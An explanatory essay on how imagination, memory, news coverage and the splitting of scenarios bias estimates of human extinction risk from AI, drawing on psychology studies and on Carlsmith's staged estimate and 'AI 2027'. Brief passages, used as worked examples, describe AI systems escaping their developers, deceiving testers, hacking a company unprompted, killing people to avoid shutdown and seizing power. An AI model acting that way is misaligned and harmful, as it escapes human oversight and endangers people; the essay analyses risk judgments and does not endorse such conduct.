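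Repeatedly imagining a future event doesn't always make it seem more likely either. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) studied 187 students. Some imagined achieving nine of their own goals three times each, while others searched for rotated letters. Right afterwards, the first group thought their goals no more likely than the second group did. After a ten-minute break, the first group thought them less likely, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had expected imagining the goals to make them seem more likely.

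People have usually thought a lot about their own goals, so imagining them a few more times may have little effect. If so, another extinction scenario would also change an experienced risk researcher's estimate less than a newcomer's. But the researcher's estimate could still be biased by scenarios they read years ago. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 experiment by Craig Anderson in which people's added confidence in a theory they had been led to explain lasted at least a week, so sleeping on an estimate may not be enough to remove the effect.

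Knowing that a scenario is invented may not fully protect people from its influence either. In *If I imagine it, then it happened*, Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo (2014) had people imagine picking a particular playing card and then sort sentences by pressing one of two keys. People responded faster when sentences about the imagined card shared a key with true sentences than with false ones, even though they acknowledged that they hadn't picked the card. The study measured reaction times rather than probability estimates, but it suggests that a novel about the end of the world could have some effect even on readers who remain aware that it's fiction.

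### Remote chances, and what nobody has tested

Someone can accept that a chance is tiny and still give it a lot of weight. Koehler and Macchi (2004), in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, tested this with mock jurors who read about murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence and the defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors took the claim more seriously if the description of the statistic made it easy to imagine other people who would also match. Some of the wording differences that influenced them were logically irrelevant.

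Suppose an innocent person has a 1-in-100,000 chance of matching the evidence. Jurors who hear a lawyer call this "a 0.001% chance" might not think of any other suspect, but they can picture ten if the lawyer says that about ten people in a city of a million would match. Extinction risks can be reworded in the same way. "A 0.1% risk this century" is abstract, while "out of a thousand Earths like ours, one loses everyone by 2100" helps the reader picture a particular Earth where it happens.

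None of these experiments asked about human extinction, and most dealt with everyday possibilities. The baseball fans gave the Expos a 46% chance before explaining anything, so we can't tell how far an estimate of 5% would move. The increase from 46% to 69% multiplied the odds by about 2.6. If explaining a scenario always had that effect, 5% would become 12%. If it instead added the same 23 percentage points, 5% would become 28%. Explaining a scenario that people consider barely possible might also leave their estimate almost unchanged.

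The closest evidence comes from two 2021 studies on COVID-19, listed in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. One found that imagining a personalized scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission only for older adults. The other found that combining facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risks. So picturing a disaster can make an estimate more accurate, at least when the person also gets good information and had underestimated the danger.

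The older results also call for caution because most of these experiments date from before preregistration was common in psychology. Preregistration commits researchers to a design and an analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a finding. The studies of repetition were also small, with about 30 participants each. Hirt and Markman called the effect of explanation robust, and Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown that explaining an event increases confidence in it, but this consistency is weaker evidence if journals were more willing to publish positive results. I think the direction of the effect is well supported for ordinary events that people can easily picture, but assuming even the same direction for extinction is an extrapolation.

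A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give all participants the same facts about AI, then randomly assign them to explain how humanity dies out by 2100, explain how it survives, or do arithmetic problems. Comparing the three groups' risk estimates would show the effect of each exercise. Half of the participants should be people who work on the subject, since theirs are the estimates people quote.

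### Arguing for the other side

The best-supported remedy is to make a serious case for a different answer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants normally averaged 72% confidence and were right 63% of the time. When they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, they averaged 70% confidence and were right 67% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about nine percentage points to three.

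A second experiment showed that the improvement came mostly from the reasons against. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only those who wrote just a reason against became significantly better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Writing a reason in favor changed nothing, presumably because people had already thought of one. The group that wrote both did not improve significantly either, and their reasons against often only qualified their reasons in favor. People found it hard to argue against their own answers. The researchers had to drop 11 participants who were asked to do so but wrote only or mostly reasons in favor.

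Hirt and Markman report that in Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased didn't help, while instructing them to consider alternatives did. Motivation can help, though. In a 1995 study by Schuette and Fazio, people who expected to justify their judgments to others and have them compared with experts' judgments no longer read the evidence in a biased way.

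The alternative has to be believable to lower the estimate much. Some of the baseball fans who explained an Expos victory went on to explain a victory by another team. The estimate for the Expos fell from 69% to 45% when that team was the St. Louis Cardinals and to 51% when it was the Chicago Cubs, both reasonable contenders. It was still 64% when the other team was the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last. Explaining a believable alternative also made people think more highly of the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division but whose victory most of these fans hadn't been asked to explain. Once people had taken one alternative seriously, they seemed to consider others as well.

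The remedy can remove the effect of explaining a scenario and still leave the estimate wrong. In a third study, Hirt and Markman had 307 students judge whether taking risks makes someone a better firefighter, using examples with no relationship between the two. Students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those who explained why risk-takers succeed estimated 0.65. Those who explained two different relationships estimated about 0.3, roughly the same error as the students who explained nothing.

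It also doesn't always work. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork found that people still made exaggerated guesses about word pairs after considering alternative answers. They think people judge each possible outcome separately, so a second likely-looking answer does little to make the first look less likely.

### Trying it on an extinction scenario

Suppose a researcher spends a morning writing a scenario in which an AI system escapes from the company that built it, designs a virus and kills everyone by 2060. At lunch, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2060 at 20%.

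They should first write down the number and anything they learned that morning and could tell a colleague, such as a weakness in virus screening they hadn't known about. A more vivid version of a story they already knew doesn't belong on the list, because it isn't new evidence.

Then they should list reasons against the scenario, without writing any in favor. "Isolated communities could cut themselves off before the virus reached them" counts, because it gives an independent reason to expect survivors, even if it turns out to be wrong. They should leave out entries like "The company would be monitoring the system, but monitoring often fails", which end up supporting the scenario.

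Next, they should imagine that it is 2061 and humanity is still here, and explain why. Perhaps an early accident frightened governments into strict limits on AI, or alignment proved easier than expected. The explanation needn't be cheerful, since humanity also avoids extinction if AI systems take control but leave people alive. But the researcher must find it plausible. A story about friendly aliens switching off the AI would be too implausible to help, like the Florida Marlins example.

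The evidence on order is mixed. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork cite a 1984 study by Hoch in which people gave more weight to whichever side they considered first, while Hirt and Markman found that the order of explanations made no difference. Starting with the less familiar side takes no extra time, so someone who has been thinking about extinction could begin with survival.

Finally, the researcher should estimate the chance again, using the same deadline and scale. If the estimate falls from 20% to 8%, the first number depended heavily on what they had just been thinking about, and they should report both until they have a better reason to choose one. A small change is mildly reassuring, but the exercise may have failed, as it did with the word pairs.

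A sceptic who says 0.1% should do the reverse and list reasons why humanity might not survive, then explain the most believable way it died out by 2060. If they can't think of one, they should ask someone who knows the subject before treating that as evidence that the risk is low. Asking only worried people to consider the opposite would tend to lower the average estimate whether or not they were right to worry.

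## Checking the effect of memory and news coverage

People can base an estimate on events they remember, from their own lives or from the news, as well as on scenarios they imagine. Many writers on risk think the news misleads people, but their argument rests mostly on one study from 1978, and later data support only half of it. They argue that newspapers and television cover murders and tornadoes so heavily that people overestimate how often these kill, and overlook diabetes. If that is right, months of headlines about AI should raise estimates of extinction.

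### Tornadoes and asthma

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. In one experiment, students saw the causes in pairs and picked the one they thought killed more Americans. Most chose tornadoes over asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. The researchers gave them one figure to start from, which for about half the group was 50,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents. They also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975. The estimates below are averages (geometric means, which limit the pull of extreme answers) for the students who got the motor vehicle figure:

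| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The students' estimates were much too close together, because they generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern. Tornadoes, floods and homicide, which they described as sensational, lay above the curve, while asthma, diabetes and stroke, which they called quiet killers, lay below it. They suggested news coverage as one reason for the difference. The more deaths the newspaper had reported from a cause, the further above the curve that cause tended to lie, with a correlation of 0.59.

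The students in the table estimated less than half the real number of homicides. Their estimate was high only compared with their estimates for other common causes of death. People who cite this study to show that the public overestimates homicide usually leave out the curve.

Botulism also doesn't fit the standard explanation that news coverage inflates estimates. It killed about two Americans a year and the newspaper reported no deaths from it, yet the students' estimate was 379. So an inflated estimate of a rare event doesn't prove that the news inflated it. Part of the explanation may be anchoring, since students who started from the 50,000 figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than students who started from 1,000 deaths by electrocution. If extinction is very unlikely, people may overestimate its probability even if they have never read news about it.

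### Biased media, less biased readers

Lichtenstein and colleagues picked out the dramatic causes by eye and never ran a statistical test of whether people misjudged them differently from the undramatic ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* and searched for replications. Only two later studies had collected both frequency estimates and a measure of media coverage for enough of the same causes, one with 45 participants in Germany and the other with 85 in Switzerland.

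Pachur used the 1978 team's own descriptions to sort 39 of the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, then gave every cause a relative rank:

relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

Ranks run from 0 for the rarest cause to 1 for the most common. Tornadoes were the tenth rarest of the 41 causes, so their actual rank was 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225. They ranked 0.825 in the newspaper counts, which is 0.6, or 24 places, higher than their actual rank. In the students' estimates in the table above, they ranked 0.325, which is 0.1, or four places, higher.

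Ranks are worth comparing because they can be less sensitive than absolute estimates to how a question is asked. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people in four formally equivalent ways how lethal various causes of death were. People ranked the causes similarly each time, but their absolute estimates varied enormously.

Pachur then fitted a regression, an equation that separates the influence of several factors:

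judged rank − actual rank = a + b × drama + c × actual rank

Drama is 1 for a dramatic cause and 0 for an undramatic one, so b measures how much higher people rank a dramatic cause than an equally common undramatic one. A second regression estimated the effect of media coverage in the same way. Pachur used a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence against an effect as well as for one. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor an equation that includes drama over one that leaves it out. Values above 1 favor an effect of drama and values below 1 favor no effect, but values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive.

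| What drama might distort | b | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media coverage, 3 datasets | 0.256 | 0.154 to 0.358 | 2,430 |
| People's estimates, 3 datasets | 0.032 | −0.029 to 0.093 | 0.137 |
| People's estimates, 11 datasets | 0.051 | −0.005 to 0.107 | 0.397 |

In a list of 41 causes, media coverage moved a dramatic cause up about ten places relative to an undramatic one, while people's estimates moved it up one or two places, if at all. Only the 1978 data showed a clear effect on people's estimates, with a Bayes factor of 8.2. The Bayes factor was 0.217 in both the German and the Swiss data, which is moderate evidence against an effect.

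Pachur's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", slightly overstates the result. Drama may well distort people's estimates a little, though far less than it distorts the news. The last row adds eight datasets with no measure of media coverage, for a total of 11, and its Bayes factor is inconclusive. When Pachur replaced the two categories with 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was, the 11 datasets showed a small effect whose interval excluded zero.

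Pachur thinks people notice where their examples come from, discounting deaths they have only heard about in the media and relying on deaths among people they know. All three studies had also measured how often each cause had killed someone in participants' social circles. This predicted their estimates well, with a Bayes factor of about 120, while media coverage did not (0.17). Relying on acquaintances would be sensible, because deaths in people's circles tracked the national statistics somewhat better than media coverage did. However, the evidence is only correlational, because nobody varied what participants had seen or whom they knew.

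Despite these findings, news coverage may still inflate estimates of extinction risk. Comparing ranks can't reveal an error that leaves the order unchanged, so someone who overestimated every cause of death tenfold would look perfectly accurate. In arguments about p(doom), people disagree about the size of the number. Lichtenstein and colleagues also suspected that drama has more influence on judgments of hazards without good statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal in their day. People seem to prefer judging a risk by deaths among people they know, which they can't do for human extinction.

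### How much comes to mind, and how easily

"Availability" can mean how many examples a person recalls or how easy it feels to recall them. The two usually go together, but the evidence behind them differs a lot.

In Tversky and Kahneman's spelling task, people overestimated how often letters such as K come first in a word, and this result has held up well. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the task with about 2,900 people. The average answer leaned towards the first position by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized and precisely measured effect (0.46 to 0.54). But people recall more words that start with K and also recall them more easily, so the task can't show which kind of availability is responsible.

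In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate their own assertiveness. The people who described twelve had more evidence of being assertive but found the task harder. They rated themselves as less assertive than the people who described six, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

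If the finding holds for extinction, someone who quickly thinks of three ways AI could kill everyone would end up more worried than someone who struggles to think of ten. Arguing for the other side could also backfire, because a researcher who tried to write a long list of reasons humanity will survive, and got stuck at number seven, might come away more pessimistic.

In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 582 effects from 263 studies of this kind. In the experiments closest to the original, the average correlation between listing fewer examples and giving the predicted answer was 0.25. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the method, and the researchers preferred the upper end of that range. How easy people said the task had felt accounted for only about half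 of the uncorrected effect.

The Replication Index blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* argues that even the corrected figures are far too high. Seven of the data points came from samples of fewer than ten people, and six of these came from a single dissertation, whose 198 children appeared in the analysis as many tiny groups. The original correction gave each of these groups as much weight as a study of more than 1,300 people. Giving larger samples more weight reduced the effect to 0.006, with an interval from −0.040 to 0.052. A new analysis using one main result from each published study also found an effect close to zero.

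Corrections like these depend on assumptions, and a few large samples strongly influenced the reweighted result, so new experiments are better evidence. Yeager and colleagues repeated the assertiveness study with 1,325 people in 2019 and found no significant effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it with 661 people in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) and didn't find the effect either. The paper also reports three studies on how confident eyewitnesses are when they identify a suspect. In three of its four studies, the task felt harder when the researchers meant it to, but none showed any effect on people's judgments.

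The effect might still hold for questions on which people have no settled view. Most people already have a settled view of how assertive they are, so a few minutes of listing examples may not change it. Replication Index points to stronger results in a handful of studies on less familiar questions, such as how expensive people think a shop is after recalling a few or many of its cheap products. Many people's views on extinction are probably more like their views on an unfamiliar shop than their views on their own assertiveness. But nobody has repeated those studies with a preregistered design. Until someone does, there is little reason to correct an estimate of extinction for how easily the examples came to mind, and it matters more what the examples were and where they came from.

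### Floods that nobody remembers

If people judge a danger by the examples they remember, they are likely to neglect one that has never happened. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky used this argument to suggest that people underestimate the risk of human extinction.

His evidence comes from floods. Many people refuse to buy flood insurance even when subsidies make it much cheaper than the risk would justify. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates described people on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience", who treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst that can happen. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees prevent small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. When a large flood gets through, it destroys so much that the average yearly damage is higher than before.

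Experience is a poor guide to rare risks. If a river floods a town in 1% of years, someone who has lived there for 30 years has a 74% chance (0.99 to the 30th power) of never having seen a flood. Judging by experience alone, they would put the risk at zero. Another 22% of such residents have seen exactly one flood and would put the yearly risk at 1 in 30, more than three times the true figure. Most residents would underestimate the risk and a minority would overestimate it. Experience can't lead a minority to overestimate the risk of human extinction in this way, because nobody alive has seen it happen, however high the risk is.

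The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener named the problem in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), arguing that societies mismanage rare catastrophes because people ignore dangers they have no examples of (an "unavailability heuristic"), people are numb to mass death, and penalties are too weak to deter those who create the risk. In a tragedy of the commons, by contrast, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can learn from the damage and agree on limits. Wiener later applied his argument to existential risk in a public lecture, described in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

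These are arguments by analogy, since neither author measured how people's estimates of extinction risk change. The flood evidence is also about behavior rather than belief. A homeowner who knows the river could flood might still skip insurance because they expect the government to pay for repairs.

The argument also seems to conflict with the 1978 study, in which people overestimated rare causes of death, and with the college graduates who gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2100. The difference is probably that a researcher asked these people about the risks. A question about botulism makes people think about it when they might otherwise not do so for years. Someone can neglect extinction in daily life and still answer 5% in a survey, so neither fact tells us much about the other.

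### Films, headlines and colleagues

People have no real examples of extinction to recall, but they have seen films in which machines turn on their makers, and since July 2026 they may also remember news reports of an AI model hacking a company on its own. Whether people use these in place of real examples is an open question. Pachur's Swiss participants counted the deaths they could recall from films, novels and the news, and the totals didn't predict their estimates. But they could rely instead on deaths among people they knew. With extinction, people might treat the lack of cases as reassuring, or they might rely on the films.

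Pachur suggests that whether people discount an example may depend on whether they can trace it to its source. If so, a film should have little effect on an estimate, because people know it was a film. A vague sense that AI keeps getting out of control, built up from posts and half-read headlines, would be harder to discount because it no longer has an obvious source.

News about AI can also lower an estimate. Humanity has survived every AI incident that people remember, and most of them did limited damage. A reader who assumes that nothing worse can happen, as Kates's flood-plain residents did with floods, will conclude that AI accidents at worst lose companies money and embarrass them. This may make AI look safer than it is. But the same reader rarely hears about the AI agents that did their jobs without trouble, since uneventful work isn't news, and that makes AI look more dangerous. Lichtenstein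 and colleagues quote a similar complaint about nuclear power, that reporters dwelt on potential catastrophes and ignored the reactors that ran safely every day.

For people who work on the risk, colleagues may influence estimates more than the news does. People can judge how common fatal strokes are reasonably well by recalling who in their circle has died of one, because each death is a real case and friends and relatives are a rough sample of the population. A safety researcher who recalls which acquaintances fear extinction is counting opinions, and if 30 of their 40 closest contacts are worried, that mostly reflects where they work. The chief executives who told Sean Byrnes that they didn't take the threat seriously had the same problem in reverse if they mostly talked to each other.

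But colleagues are also a source of real information. If one of them has watched an unreleased model deceive its testers, their account of what happened should count for more than their level of worry.

### Finding out which way memory leans

Telling people about these biases doesn't seem to help. In their last experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. Some students also got an explanation, with examples, of how publicity and memorable details distort judgment. On average, 53.8% of these students' answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4% for students who got no explanation.

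Requiring people to come up with specific examples before they estimate may work better. The same paper cites a 1977 study in which Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff partly reduced the bias this way. The following questions therefore require written answers. Nobody has tested these questions on estimates of extinction.

1. **What came to mind?** The person writes down the first five or six things they thought of when they heard the question, and notes whether each came from their own experience, an acquaintance, the news, fiction or an argument.
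2. **Which of these would exist even if the risk were tiny?** Studios would make films about murderous machines either way, so the films come off the list. If little is left and the estimate is high, memory has probably raised it.
3. **What is the worst related event they remember?** If their main reason for a low number is that nothing worse has happened so far, memory has probably lowered it.
4. **What would they not have heard about?** Someone who can describe five AI failures and no routine successes should suspect that their estimate is too high. Someone who sees AI only as a handy tool should look for the failures.
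5. **Who do they talk to about it?** "Everyone I know is worried" and "nobody I know is worried" are both weak reasons. It is more useful to ask what those people have seen.
6. **Where does the risk rank?** They put it in order with, say, a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic that each kill a tenth of humanity. As Fischhoff and MacGregor's results suggest, the order may stay the same while the numbers jump around with the wording. In that case the format of the question is a more likely culprit than memory.

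Suppose a safety researcher who puts the risk at 15% lists the July hack, two films, a frightening novel and an argument about how companies train AI. After the second question, only the hack and the argument are left. If the researcher wouldn't defend 15% based on those two alone, the estimate should come down. An executive who puts the risk at 0.1% might list a chatbot that invented a refund policy and a product demonstration that failed on stage. Both are failures of incompetent AI, so they are weak evidence of what a competent system could do. The executive should read about how the July hack worked before repeating 0.1%.

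## Breaking a catastrophe into scenarios without distorting the total

People who estimate extinction risk often split it into scenarios, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, and judge the probability of each. Listing scenarios may remind them of dangers they had forgotten, but it can also change their total when they have learned nothing new. Adding up separate estimates for many scenarios tends to give too high a total, while splitting one scenario into stages and multiplying their probabilities can give a number that is far too low.

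### Support theory

In 1994, Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description calls up a certain amount of support, meaning the evidence for it that comes to mind, and people weigh this against the support for the alternative:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative. Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. It usually increases support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more salient.

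In the standard example, people separately judge the chances that someone died of heart disease, of cancer and of any other natural cause. Their answers tend to add up to more than the chance they give for "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged an event more likely when it was broken into specific cases, and less likely when its alternative was broken down instead. Their probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%, but when there were more than two possibilities the total was higher.

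The excess was larger when the evidence fitted several possibilities, as news about AI often does. Someone who reads about the July hack may raise their estimates for an AI-designed virus, an attack on power grids and a robot coup without asking how much the total should rise.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Researchers gave a fictional missing-person case to 32 men with experience planning searches. Those who first considered five ways the missing man could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he was outside it than those who considered ways he could still be inside. The effect can also make people more hopeful. Redelmeier and colleagues found in 1995 that listing the ways a patient might survive raised estimates of the patient's chance of survival.

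Suppose "human extinction by 2100" calls up 5 units of support and "humanity survives" calls up 95. Someone then lists four extinction scenarios with 3 units each, or lists ways of surviving that bring the support for survival to 150:

| Extinction | Survival | Calculation | Judged probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a whole | Named as a whole | 5 ÷ (5 + 95) | 5% |
| Four scenarios | Named as a whole | 12 ÷ (12 + 95) | 11% |
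| Four scenarios | Ways of surviving listed | 12 ÷ (12 + 150) | 7% |
| Named as a whole | Ways of surviving listed | 5 ÷ (5 + 150) | 3% |

The same person with the same knowledge could therefore give any estimate from 3% to 11%. The 7% estimate isn't necessarily right, but it comes from treating both sides the same way. Readers of a book with a chapter on each way humanity could die out, and none on how it might survive, are in the situation shown in the second row.

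### Lists that lower an estimate

Listing more possibilities sometimes lowers an estimate. Under support theory this should never happen, because each extra possibility adds support or at worst adds nothing. In 1999, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, then varied how typical the listed examples were. Typical examples had no effect on the estimates, and atypical ones lowered them. The researchers concluded that support theory, as it stood, couldn't explain either result.

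One suggested explanation is that people read such a description too narrowly. After reading about asthma and the flu, they may take "some other natural cause" to mean similar illnesses and forget about heart disease. A survey question about extinction "from a gamma-ray burst, a physics experiment or some other cause" could have the same effect. If these unusual examples produced only 2 units of support in total, and people thought of little else, the 5% in the table would fall to 2 ÷ 97, or about 2%.

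A difference in the tasks may help explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Sloman's participants gave one number for a whole description, while people in the heart disease example gave a separate number for each part, and the sum was too high. The evidence that separate estimates add up to too much is stronger than the evidence that listing the parts within a single question raises the answer.

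People's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives can also add up to less than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions under which this happens. They think whether the total is too high or too low depends partly on how much supporting evidence people call up for each alternative. Totals of 130% and 85% both indicate an error.

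### The invasion of Poland

Detail can also distort the estimate for a single scenario. The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one, but a story with a cause and an effect often seems more likely than the effect by itself. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The table shows the average answers (geometric means) to this question, to another from the conference and to one that the researchers gave to students:

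| Outcome | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (after an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (with a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (after a California earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high for an event that could only be less likely. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mistake is hard to notice in real life for the same reason, since people who read a scenario rarely find out what they would have estimated without it.

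Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number pulls up their estimate of the chance that both will happen. They think the oil example showed a smaller effect because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. An added cause seems most persuasive when it is plausible but not obvious. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the description of the killing added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Similarly, "an AI kills everyone to stop them from switching it off" may seem more likely than "an AI kills everyone".

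The fallacy doesn't occur with every story. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, using two personality sketches from earlier studies. One group estimated that 10 out of 100 people like Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, were bank tellers. Another group estimated that 19 were bank tellers and feminists. For James, a college dropout from a family of artists, the estimates were 18 Republicans and 15 Republicans who were also artists, so there was no fallacy. Both sketches were descriptions of people rather than forecasts, and the Poland result doesn't seem to have been replicated on a similar scale.

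Asking about both events side by side and in counts reduces this error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. Chandrashekar's participants also estimated counts, but each saw only one description of Linda, so they had no second estimate to compare.

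### What to make of "AI 2027"

The best-known detailed story about AI is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company as it develops superintelligence. Chinese spies steal one of the company's models in early 2027, and in one of the two endings AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

The authors say that writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. They also wanted to make predictions concrete enough that people could later check who was right. Both are good reasons to write a scenario, even an improbable one. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them to set probabilities can be highly misleading.

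If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11% chance. "AI 2027" has far more than ten turning points. A reader who finishes it thinking events will probably happen as it describes has almost certainly been misled by its detail.

But a critic can misuse the same arithmetic. We learn little about the probability of extinction by showing that the exact story is very unlikely, because humanity could still die out in another way if the theft of the model failed or happened in 2029. To estimate the probability of extinction, we need to consider all the ways it could happen, including those nobody has written a story about.

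Stories can also make people too optimistic. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking in scenarios favors outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a company's safety plan works only if ten measures all hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding regardless of the others. Each measure sounds reliable, but the plan has about a 40% chance of failing.

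### Multiplying too many cautious numbers

The usual protection against a seductive story is to estimate its stages one at a time and multiply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for a catastrophe by 2070. His six stages, each assuming the ones before it, were:

- Building capable AI systems that plan and act on their own becomes possible and affordable (65%).
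- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Making them safe is much harder than making systems that look attractive to use but would seek power (40%).
- Some of these systems do seek power and cause great damage (65%).
- They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity (40%).
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

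The total is very sensitive to small changes in the stage probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 2%, yet few people know their own opinion of such questions to within ten points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages also biases the total downwards, and calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give a stage 97% or 99%, even when that is right, and the underestimates compound. If the right number for each of six stages is 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously writes 75% for each gets 18%.

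When people estimate the chance of a later stage, they also fail to imagine properly that the earlier stages have already happened. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which produced an overall chance of about 2%. But if Trump had survived five stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than he was that summer, so his chance at the sixth should have been well above 50%. The estimate was flawed regardless of the result, though Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

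The same applies to AI. In a world where power-seeking systems have already caused great damage, those systems are probably more capable than we would assume today, and the people in charge are probably less capable. The probability for the next stage should reflect that.

Yudkowsky's third complaint is that the event may happen without every stage. Carlsmith's number covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. Anyone who quotes it as their p(doom) leaves out other catastrophes, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to build a weapon.

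Staged estimates are still useful because they show exactly where two people disagree. A single estimate for the whole story also has the opposite bias, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen. A simple way to check a staged estimate is to merge some of the stages. Carlsmith's first three multiply to 21% and his last three to 25%. Someone who accepts all six numbers should also accept a 21% chance that the first three conditions hold by 2070, and a 25% chance that permanent disaster follows if they do. If either number seems wrong when they consider it directly, they need to revise the estimates for the individual stages.

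### Eighteen risks above 10%

In the survey that Axios reported in July, experts rated 24 AI risks separately and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The team, which included MIT researchers, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

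Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they didn't assess the joint probability of the risks and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how strong that correlation is. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same disaster lay behind all of them, that chance would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

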